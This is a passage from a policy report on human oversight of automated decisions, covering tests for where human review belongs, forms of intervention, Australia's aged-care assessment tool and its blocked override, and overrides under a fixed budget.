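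Another 153 people compared staff and programs directly, on a scale from −3 (staff more appropriate) to +3 (program more appropriate). When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24, a slight preference for staff. It rose to +0.33 when the program made fewer errors and +0.89 when it performed much better. The preference also reversed when the program was more flexible or less biased. In a final study with 310 people, preferences did not differ significantly between centres that followed strict rules and those that devised their own, although the researchers had expected more support for staff in the latter.

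These participants were choosing a system for imaginary patients, and they had reliable performance ratings, which real applicants hardly ever get. Rolison and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people preferred a doctor's assessment even when a program did equally well or better. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as unusual, and weaker when the decision concerned an average person. Someone may therefore accept software for a national waiting list and still want a human to hear her own case. Public resistance can also lead to worse results. Huq notes that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes because of community pressure, and people choosing without the tool found far fewer.

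### Five tests for where a human belongs

Review is expensive, so an agency has to show that the review prevents severe harm. If a later correction can undo that harm, checking after the decision may be enough. The argument about unforeseen cases is strongest where cases vary widely. Review before a decision takes time, and the delay may itself do harm. People who can easily go elsewhere already have some protection, but people without that option depend on the organisation to correct its mistakes.

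Hoffmann's framework for US agencies has five factors: the interests at stake, the nature of the decision, the technology's limits, the role of humans and the legal constraints. She wants agencies to use them to ask whether AI should make a decision at all, since existing impact assessments mostly assume that it will. Her factors overlap with severity and variety, but she does not list time or the ability to leave separately, and both matter a good deal in the cases below.

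| Test | Refusal of benefits | Approval of benefits | Emergency power cut | Personalised feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | High | Low for the applicant | Low for most, possibly fatal for a few | Low per item, possibly high over years |
| Can a correction undo it? | Partly | Usually | Yes, except for injury or death | Hardly, once harm has built up |
| Variety of cases | High | High, but matters less | High among households | High |
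| Time for a person to decide | Days or weeks | Days, but delay hurts | Seconds | A fraction of a second |
| Can people go elsewhere? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Adults more easily than children |
| Where a human belongs | Before the refusal takes effect | Checking samples afterwards | Setting priorities before, restoring power after | Design decisions and user controls |

The case for keeping a human is stronger for refusing a benefit than for approving one, even though the same software may make both decisions. A wrongful refusal can do lasting harm to someone who has no savings, whereas a wrongful approval costs the programme money, and the agency can stop further payments when it notices. But the applicant is safe only if the agency does not then demand the money back, so automating both approvals and repayment demands only postpones the harm.

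Power cuts show that the severity of a decision doesn't by itself justify requiring human approval. When a large power station fails, automatic equipment may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to stop the whole grid from collapsing. A household with a ventilator could be among them, but if an engineer stopped to consider that household, everyone might lose power. People therefore have to decide in advance which hospitals and neighbourhoods to spare, and afterwards whom to reconnect first. Human approval makes more sense for planned cuts that rotate between districts over several days, because there is time to hear from the household with the ventilator.

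For a video feed, the tests give a sensible answer only when applied to decisions about the feed's design, such as whether to play the next video automatically or to reward the system for the time people spend watching, rather than to the choice of each video. A company makes these design decisions rarely and can take months over them. They affect millions of people, many of them children whose friends all use the same app. Humans should review these decisions, and users should have controls that let them change the feed for themselves.

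### The rule that software may not reject anyone alone

The difference between refusals and approvals suggests a rule under which software may approve an application or place it in a queue, but only a person may turn it down. Nowak proposes a stricter version for humanitarian aid, in which the system builds a queue for human review and "may not reject anyone on its own". Aid is severely short, with official aid from the main donor countries down 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and Nowak sees no manual way to set priorities on the scale required. Nowak thinks technology can change work quickly where an error means a wasted trip, but should change it slowly where someone could lose their aid.

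Huq considered having humans review only unfavourable decisions, but rejected the idea. He expected that education and money would determine who appealed, and that some people with weak claims would win. The one-sided rule largely avoids that objection, because a person reviews every refusal before it takes effect, without anyone having to appeal. Hoffmann describes a lawsuit in which patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI program to deny care after hospital stays, and that nine out of ten denials were reversed on appeal. In March 2026 a court ordered the company to disclose the program's error rates. The alleged figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it can't be applied to the rest, but those patients had to appeal to get care that a human check beforehand might have given them.

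The rule does not address Huq's worry about reviewers' own errors, and it can take a lot of staff time. If a review takes half an hour, a programme that refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants needs 25 hours of staff time, and one that refuses 800 needs 400 hours. Huq mentions reviewing only people who narrowly miss the threshold. That would save time, but someone whose form records three good days instead of a typical month may miss the threshold by a wide margin and so get no review.

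When the budget is tight, a low place in the queue can also mean getting no aid. Nowak tested AllotNet's planner, which matches households with aid packages, on four household surveys, with a quarter of the money needed to meet everybody's shortfall for three months. Depending on the survey, the planner left out between 23% and 78% of the households that a standard food-security scale placed in its two worst categories. In Kismayo, Somalia, it missed 23% of them, while a simple ranking by food consumption missed 43%. In Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, the planner missed 64% and the simple ranking 38%, although the classification there relied partly on estimated answers.

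Shortage explains some of this, but the planner also maximizes improvement per dollar rather than simply starting with the neediest. It counts closing a given relative shortfall equally for a household of eight and a household of two, but the larger household costs more to help, so big families tend to rank lower. The software doesn't formally reject them, but a reviewer who starts at the top of the list and stops when the money runs out will never see their files.

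Nowak acknowledges this and suggests that a programme may need an explicit constraint to protect such households. Nowak also acknowledges that a reviewer may learn little by asking the system to explain a decision. A table of 120 weights shows how the system assesses need, but the choice of aid package also depends on a network with 12,677 parameters that nobody can read in the same way. Nowak has not trained the model on real people's judgements. It passed all 16 planned checks on a synthetic population whose preferences Nowak had specified, which is evidence that the method can recover known preferences, but not yet that it would improve aid.

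Banning software would not end these omissions. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that chose recipients from mobile phone data and missed 53% of eligible rural households. Choosing by area, the government's alternative, would have missed 55% to 67%. A well-calibrated means test might have missed only about 37%, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have.

The one-sided rule protects people only if "reject" includes placing someone so low in the queue that the money runs out before it reaches them. It also has to include cutting existing help, since Arkansas's program approved Dobbs for care but reduced her hours. The person who turns somebody down must also have considered the case, because an official who confirms 800 refusals in an afternoon complies with the wording of the rule but leaves the applicants no better off. Nowak does not regard human oversight as a guarantee, and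 cites Green's (2021) critique in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

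## Forms of intervention and what each needs to work

An official who confirms 800 refusals in a four-hour afternoon may have full power to reverse any of them, but she has 18 seconds for each. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to reduce the risks of an automated system. She must be able to change the outcome (causal power) and know enough about the case and the system to see when to act (epistemic access). She also needs self-control, which tiredness or a very dull job can take away, and she must want to prevent the harm ("fitting intentions"). On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and she is effective if she also meets the fourth.

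People seem to notice when these conditions are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseers in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and had contributed less to a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) builds on the four conditions and concentrates on what an organisation should give its reviewers, such as time and training. Reviewers' needs also depend on the form of intervention.

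| Form | Who acts | On what information | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a denial | An official | The file and the system's result | Before the refusal takes effect | Confirms or stops the refusal |
| Front-line override | An assessor, adviser or clinician | The file and direct contact with the person | While handling the case | Replaces the result |
| Escalation | A specialist or superior | The file and the reason for referral | When a case meets a stated condition | Moves the decision to someone with more authority |
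| Appeal | The affected person, then a reviewer | The decision letter and any new evidence | After the decision | May reverse one decision |
| Suspension | A manager, regulator or court | Patterns across many cases | When a fault becomes apparent | Stops the system for a group or for everybody |
| User's override | The affected person | Their own circumstances | While the system is acting | Stops the system for that person |

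### Approval before a denial takes effect

When an official must approve a refusal before it takes effect, an applicant who already receives help can keep it in the meantime. The usual weakness is that the official sees the software's answer first. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to the facts that fit it. An agency can hide the result until the official has recorded her own view, as some radiology departments do, but this means doing the work twice, and people tend to like such systems less.

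Approval also requires someone available to give it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. In an early validation there, the software scored a random patient with tuberculosis above a random patient without it about 84% of the time. It can run in remote places with no trained reader on site, so a patient may be sent home with untreated tuberculosis before any clinician has looked at the image. Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement for such systems. If that meant a radiologist had to approve every result, many clinics would probably have to stop screening. It would be more realistic to send doubtful images to a clinician elsewhere and to check any image when the patient asks.

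### Override by a front-line worker

The person who meets the applicant often knows things that the form leaves out. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, however, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

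A low override rate is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the tool was right in 95% of cases, officers who overrode only its mistakes would have followed it equally often. The audit would have to establish whether the officers disagreed with the tool when it was wrong.

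Front-line workers can also use an override to do harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. An agency that gives its staff this power therefore has to review how they use it.

### Escalation for exceptional cases

Escalation saves time by reserving senior staff for difficult cases, if something identifies those cases. The EDPS suggests that benefits software should pass a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. It also warns that software often fails to detect cases it isn't equipped to handle, and may continue even when it registers high uncertainty.

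Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a technique that uses a calculation to determine when software hands a decision to a person. The software produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who chose from the set made more accurate decisions.

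If a system refers cases to a human only when the data look ambiguous, it will miss an applicant who was assessed on three good days, because that applicant's data look clear. People therefore have to trigger some reviews themselves, such as an assessor who thinks the home doesn't match the answers or an applicant who says the week was unusual.

Escalation can also fail when the people who receive it don't act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for recording who monitors a system and how each person may intervene. When they tried it on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither overseer would take responsibility.

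### Appeal by the affected person

An appeal depends on the person affected, who knows least about the system. She needs to be told that a decision was made, given reasons specific enough to dispute, and offered a reviewer outside the office that refused her. The chatbots used by mobile health services in Ghana give no recognisable decision. They ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care, and Brown and Yamoah point out that some patients may rely mainly on that recommendation. A patient who follows mistaken advice to stay at home has no decision letter to appeal against, and may not know that AI assessed her.

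The EDPS wants organisations to search complaints and appeals for patterns and use them to correct the software, so that one person's appeal can help others. That works only if enough people complain for a pattern to show.

### Suspension and a return to manual work

A person who reviews cases one at a time may never see that the same fault affects hundreds of people. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual results, systemic oversight of the software's performance over time, and compliance oversight, which checks whether the software meets legal and contractual duties. In their example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while the clinical lead suspends the software for the conditions it is misreading and reports the problem to the vendor. The hospital can keep using the software for other patients.

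The power to suspend a system has to belong to someone who will hear about its faults. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades for pupils who had not sat exams, and about 40% received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Manual work must also follow a sound rule, which the manual version of Robodebt did not. The agency needs enough trained people to do this work. If it has dismissed them, nobody gets a decision while the system is suspended.

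### An override that the user holds

Some systems let the affected person intervene without asking anyone. Xcel Energy, a power company, runs a programme in Colorado called AC Rewards that lets it adjust households' smart thermostats on hot days to reduce strain on the grid. In 2022 it paid households $100 for joining and $25 a year. Normally, anyone who felt too hot could turn the air conditioning back up.

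On a Tuesday in August 2022, 22,000 Xcel customers lost control of their thermostats for hours while it was more than 90°F (32°C) outside, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's home locked at 78 or 79°F, and others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that a unit at a power plant had gone offline. Xcel's website said that customers could not override some emergency events, but Talarico did not know this could happen.

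Xcel Energy's terms let its Minnesota customers override "voluntary events" by leaving at any time. They could not leave "mandatory events", which required an official alert that the grid could no longer meet expected demand. When a regulator in South Dakota asked whether everybody could opt out at once, the company replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could, except in a mandatory event.

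That exception is reasonable. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) examined 6,389 North American thermostats and found that users overrode the power company 12.9% of the time, which reduced the expected savings by a roughly similar share. A company can plan for that on an ordinary afternoon, but outdoor temperature and the length of the event both affected the rate, so the usual figure may not hold in a heatwave. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, describes the emergency alternative of rolling blackouts, in which whole areas take turns losing power, and most people would prefer a house at 79°F to that.

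The lack of any other way to intervene is harder to defend. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never joined the programme, and that when he rang Xcel, no supervisor was available and nobody called back for more than a week. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repairman because she thought her air conditioner had broken, before learning that she belonged to a different Xcel programme, which she had joined a decade earlier. An Xcel vice president agreed that the company should look for ways to communicate better. Xcel could also agree exemptions in advance with people whose illnesses make heat dangerous, and let telephone staff release individual thermostats. Releasing 50 of the 22,000 thermostats would have made almost no difference to the grid.

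### Seven requirements and how to test them

**Authority to change the result.** Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default. An auditor can have a reviewer reverse the decision in a test case and then check whether the payment or care plan changes. If a manager or the software can restore the original result without giving a reason, the reviewer can only make suggestions.

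**Reviewers need enough time for each case.** In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer and found they could not do it. Afterwards they preferred to concentrate on selected answers, including borderline cases in which a student might unfairly fail. An agency can time a few careful reviews and multiply the average time by the number of cases. If the total exceeds its staff hours, it needs more reviewers or fewer cases to review.

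The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the accept button for individual tests, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to judge each one. Leaving it out is sensible for marking, but it would be dangerous for refusals of care, because a refusal would take effect whenever nobody intervened. The study was small, and the researchers did not test whether the new screens helped anyone catch more errors.

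**Competence.** The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, since seeing them can reduce automation bias. It also describes how airport security keeps screeners alert by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted the threat. An agency could test its reviewers the same way, using old files whose correct outcome it knows. Including wrongful and correct refusals would show how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

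**Access to the facts and the system's reasons.** A reviewer who sees only a score can check little more than the arithmetic, so she also needs the original answers, the rule or factors that produced the result, and a way to contact the applicant. Explanations can also mislead. In an experiment cited by the EDPS, clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A useful test is to remove or alter an important fact in a sample file and see whether the reviewer notices and can find the right information.

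**No penalty for disagreeing.** Sterz and colleagues point out that staff may avoid overrides if they have to file a report after each one. Targets can have the same effect. The EDPS says that many Robodebt employees processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. Users can face penalties too. Xcel Energy's Minnesota terms let it remove customers who opted out too often, and the company told the South Dakota regulator in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs. An auditor can test for penalties by comparing the time and paperwork needed to agree with the system and to disagree with it, and by asking what happened to the last few people whose overrides turned out to be wrong.

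**A record of overrides.** The record should show who changed what and why, and what happened afterwards. This conflicts with the previous requirement if only overrides need an explanation, so it is better to ask for a short reason for accepting the system's decision too. An auditor should be able to get the override rate for each office and each group of applicants, and an example of a fault that the agency corrected because of the record. An office with no overrides may have a manager who forbids them.

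Taking over from an automated system requires staff who can do the work themselves. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, whose training had not prepared them to fly manually in those conditions, failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Benefit officers have more time than pilots, but they also lose skills they never use. An agency can switch the software off for a day, have staff decide a set of cases by hand, and check the results.

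### One refusal, handled in two ways

Suppose Joan has multiple sclerosis, with symptoms that come and go. She receives 20 hours of home care a week. An assessor visits after three good days, and the software gives her 7 points when she needs 9. It drafts a letter to end her care.

In a sound process, the agency holds the letter and Joan's care continues. Joan has mentioned that it was an unusually good week, so the assessor has ticked a box that sends her case to a specialist, who has 40 minutes to review it. The specialist reads the notes before she sees the score, finds that last year's assessment recorded help with washing and dressing, and rings Joan and her carer. They tell her that Joan can't dress herself on about 12 days a month. The specialist restores the 20 hours on her own authority and writes two sentences explaining why. At the end of the month, a manager sees that reviewers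 have overruled the software for nine people with similar conditions. He suspends automatic scoring for that group, and assessors decide those cases by hand until the agency has changed the three-day rule. If the specialist had agreed with the software, Joan would have received a letter naming the facts that counted against her, and could have appealed to a separate panel while her care continued.

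In a nominal process, Joan has the same illness and the same 7 points. The assessor's form has nowhere to record an unusual week. The draft decision goes to an officer who has 60 others to clear that day and whose weekly target counts closed files. Her screen shows Joan's name, the score and a large green button marked "Confirm". To disagree, she must complete a two-page form and get her manager's signature. She presses the button after 20 seconds. Joan receives a letter saying that an officer has reviewed her case, and her care stops ten days later. When Joan appeals, the same department checks that the points were added correctly, which they were. The agency correctly states in its annual report that a person approved every refusal.

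## Australia's aged-care assessments: a tool that assessors could not overrule

In the second version of Joan's case, the officer could have disagreed with the score by completing a form and getting her manager's signature. Australian assessors have had no such option for ongoing home care since 1 November 2025. They enter an older person's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), software that determines how much government funding the person gets. They must accept the result even when they think it is wrong.

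The rule took effect on the same day as a new Aged Care Act and a new home care programme, Support at Home. Within 13 months, the Senate, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had all called for someone to have the power to overrule the tool.

### From answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or telephones the person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, covering matters such as memory, depression and incontinence. An algorithm then places the person at one of the eight levels of Support at Home, in a more basic home support programme, or in neither. A separate algorithm gives people in Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait.

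The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the classification algorithm "rules-based", so identical answers should always produce the same level. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The algorithm starts with what the person can do unaided, then takes account of how well existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

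Two widowers who can't shower safely alone would look alike in the first layer but different in the second if only one has a daughter who helps him every morning. If she moves away, his result is out of date even though his health is the same. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, has asked the government to allow for changes in people's circumstances after the assessment.

The government set out the first two layers in the Aged Care Rules 2025 but left out the regression equations used in the third. "Rules-based" is an accurate description of the tool, though some of its rules are formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of past cases.

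According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, those data included experts' estimates of how much support people would need, based on their assessment answers. An assessor who has visited someone at home may know things that the experts could not have learned from a form, so there is no obvious reason to trust the formula whenever it disagrees with the assessor.

The article also argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. They don't always compound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when a formula adds the results together, but one wrong answer can push a person across a threshold. The article's more serious criticism is that no studies have measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

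### What the trial tested

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing two existing assessment programmes with a single process. The department developed the IAT in response. In April 2023 it began a three-month trial, mainly to collect data for a new classification system. The trial produced 22,002 assessments, and the department then hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data.

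Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run a system like this for a period without letting it directly affect funding. The firm assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine the model itself, and it said that whether the system could replace the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It also urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone or proceed without further validation.

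Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people at most, took each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. That is a reasonable explanation, but the trial still produced few detailed examples of people with those conditions. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

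Accounts conflict on whether the algorithm was trialled before its introduction. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that a parliamentary hearing revealed it never was. The department cites the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's answer that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

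Both accounts could be right, because the department tested the questions and then used the answers to develop the formula. Data used to build a formula are weak evidence of how well it works for new people. The department could have got better evidence by following Taylor Fry's advice with the final version, letting people keep setting the funding while it compared their decisions with the tool's results.

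### The instruction of October 2025

Liao reports that the department had promised assessors an override in its early guidance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had also just published *What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025), which used one man's complaint to explain why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

On 31 October, the day before the new system began, the department released a revised assessment manual. It told staff in a message that assessors should not use the override to change someone's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend a residential home or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. The software kept its override function and prompted assessors for a reason whenever they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, although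 it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

The department gave a legal reason for the restriction. Under the new Act, an official called an assessment delegate decides each person's level but must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The department's legal advice was that these criteria did not allow an ongoing level different from the tool's result. The delegate may know the case well, but she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because she signs a decision she is not allowed to change. Better training or more time would not give her that power, and a new manual would do so only if the law also changed.

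Officials gave staff a briefing with suggested answers to the objections they expected. One question assumed that officials were "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer cited the 22,000 assessments used to develop the formula and noted that assessors still use their judgement when completing the tool, but it gave no figure for how often the formula is right. Another answer ruled out overrides for First Nations people; assessors were to consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

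Two remedies remained. A delegate could request the correction of an error within 42 days of the decision, and the older person could ask the department to review the decision within 28 days of being notified. A correction can fix a wrongly recorded answer, but it helps much less when every answer is accurate and the formula gives too little weight to an illness. An assessor who can edit the answers but not the result also has an incentive to exaggerate the answers when she thinks the formula has underfunded someone. If many assessors did that, the data the department uses to refine the algorithm would become less reliable.

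### The government's case for a single formula

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and equitably, so that people with similar characteristics and needs get the same amount wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The workload is also large. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

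If assessors could freely raise people's funding levels, two neighbours with the same illness could receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. Huq described a similar problem among American judges, whose sentences diverged after they gained more discretion.

But consistency is a better reason to regulate overrides than to abolish them. The formula treats people equally only on what the tool records, so if two people give the same answers and one needs much more care, identical funding is unfair to that person. The department was also already planning to track overrides. It could have limited inconsistency without removing discretion by checking the organisations that used overrides unusually often and requiring evidence for each increase.

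The department has also blamed assessors for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that this "missed the point". Assessors do make mistakes, and a wrong entry can produce a wrong level, but that doesn't explain cases in which the assessor entered everything correctly and still thinks the result is wrong.

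### Complaints and requests for review

Egan (2026) recounts in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that Ryan had already asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", a reference to Robodebt. In March 2026 Rae said on the radio that the tool was "doing a good job". When another interviewer pressed him on whether a human could override it, he replied that "an algorithm is just a process". The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and an accessible way to have decisions reviewed.

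People complained about both algorithms. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and was on level 3 of four under the old programme. The new algorithm put the partner on level 3 of eight, with much less support, and they can no longer afford the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that followed from the tool's result.

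The tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly deteriorating cases of motor neurone disease as urgent. On 3 June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. It also began a "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight.

The petition cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. Those deaths are evidence of a shortage of care, not of a faulty formula, because that year ended before the IAT became mandatory.

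Liao reports 989 requests for review in roughly the first seven months after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about a tenfold rise in the monthly rate. Some of the increase may be due to a new programme with new charges and to publicity about the tool.

By early June the department had closed 606 of the requests. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or set it aside in 132, or 59% of those 224 cases. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unaccounted for in Liao's figures. The 59% covers only people who asked for a review, but it is high enough to justify checking the decisions for a random sample of people who did not.

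### The Senate's bill

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, as the Australian Greens announced in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens co-sponsored it with the conservative Coalition and an independent senator, David Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overrule the tool if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority, require more transparent decision notices, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to have a backdated reassessment. Liao adds that the notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool.

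Before the vote, the government offered human intervention only in "outlier" cases. Leaders of aged-care organisations wanted professional judgement to be available in every assessment. One of these organisations, the industry body Ageing Australia, had given the government more than 150 examples of what it considered incorrect results. Its members are providers that benefit from higher funding, but that interest doesn't make the examples wrong.

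Anne Ruston, the Coalition senator who introduced the bill, argued that the separate pathway for motor neurone disease proved her case. "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't," she said. But a formula can work for most people and fail badly for those with a rare disease that progresses quickly. This is one of the best reasons to allow overrides, which would help the next such group before officials had designed a special pathway for it.

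The bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and, according to the petition, the government is blocking it. The bill had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October and concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produced a result.

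The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed, read a plain-language explanation of it, and see the rules and algorithms behind it. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman warned that the tool would remain a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, an official at the department, apparently discussing the same Robodebt recommendation, had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true, because a formula can be simple enough for an expert to check and still be unclear to anyone who hasn't been given all of it.

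On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. That is a sensible test of transparency, because if a family enters the recorded answers into the published formula and gets a different level, it can ask about that specific discrepancy.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received wrong ones, so it does not show that the tool is usually wrong or that errors are rare. The finding of unreasonable administration is about how the department ran the system. It would support a right to an explanation and to an effective review even if the tool were very accurate.

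The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The best-interests ground is very broad, because almost anyone who needs care would be better off with more of it. The Ombudsman cannot impose such changes. The department "noted" the proposal and referred to its own escalation process, which covers only complex cases.

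### The committee's report and the plans for 2027

In November, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee also said that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms, and it recommended a review of what older people pay, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The Senate had asked the committee to examine Support at Home three days after the programme began. The terms of reference listed on the committee's *Support at Home Program* page covered charges, prices and the effect on hospitals.

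Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's document as an interim report that called for immediate changes to the law. The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays and forced people into hospital or residential care too early. The Ombudsman made no claim this strong about the tool's results. An inquiry that invites people to submit their experiences can show that such harm happens, but is poorly suited to measuring how often it happens or separating the formula's effects from those of a shortage of care. Yusuf Yesil, the doctor who wrote the article, also points out that letting clinicians override the tool would not fix the faults that produced the wrong results.

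The various proposals would give people quite different powers.

| Arrangement | Which cases | What a person may do | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance of October 2025 | Short-term pathways and residential care | Replace the tool's recommendation | In use since 1 November 2025 |
| Escalation process | Complex cases in which funding seems not to match needs | Change the information entered, but not the level the algorithm then produces | Announced by mid-2026 |
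| Senate's bill | Any case in which the tool underestimates need or priority | Replace the result | Passed by the Senate only |
| Ombudsman's proposal | Results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Replace the result | Noted by the department |
| New review route | Exceptional circumstances | Review the decision | Expected in January 2027 |

How much the new review route helps will depend on whether reviewers can set a different level when all the recorded answers are correct. If they can only change the answers and run the algorithm again, they will have the same difficulty as assessors do now. The government will also have to define "exceptional". The word could cover someone with an ordinary illness whom the formula has plainly underfunded, or exclude everyone without a rare disease.

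The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could collect the evidence that the Ombudsman did not, by taking a random sample of recent assessments and having two clinicians visit each person and separately set a funding level without seeing the tool's result. Two are necessary because clinicians also disagree with each other. If the tool disagreed with the clinicians no more than they disagreed with each other, a narrow override for unusual cases might be enough. If it consistently set lower levels, especially for people with conditions such as dementia, assessors would have to overrule it so often that the government would do better to change the formula as well.

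## Overrides when the budget is fixed

If Australian assessors regained the power to raise someone's funding level and the aged-care budget stayed the same, other people would get less care. Whenever supply is fixed, an override that gives one applicant a place, a bed or a kidney takes it from another, who may never find out.

### Who gives up the place

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 200 home care places, the tool gave 150 places to people among the neediest 200 and 50 to people who needed care less. Suppose reviewers go through the 800 refusals and add 40 people, 30 of whom are among the neediest. The reviewers have chosen very well, because only 50 of the refused applicants are among the neediest, and picking 40 at random would have found two or three of them.

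But the programme still has only 200 places, so 40 people must give theirs up. If the agency picks them at random from the current holders, three-quarters of them, or 30, will also be among the neediest, and the net gain is zero. If only half of the 40 are, the gain is 10.

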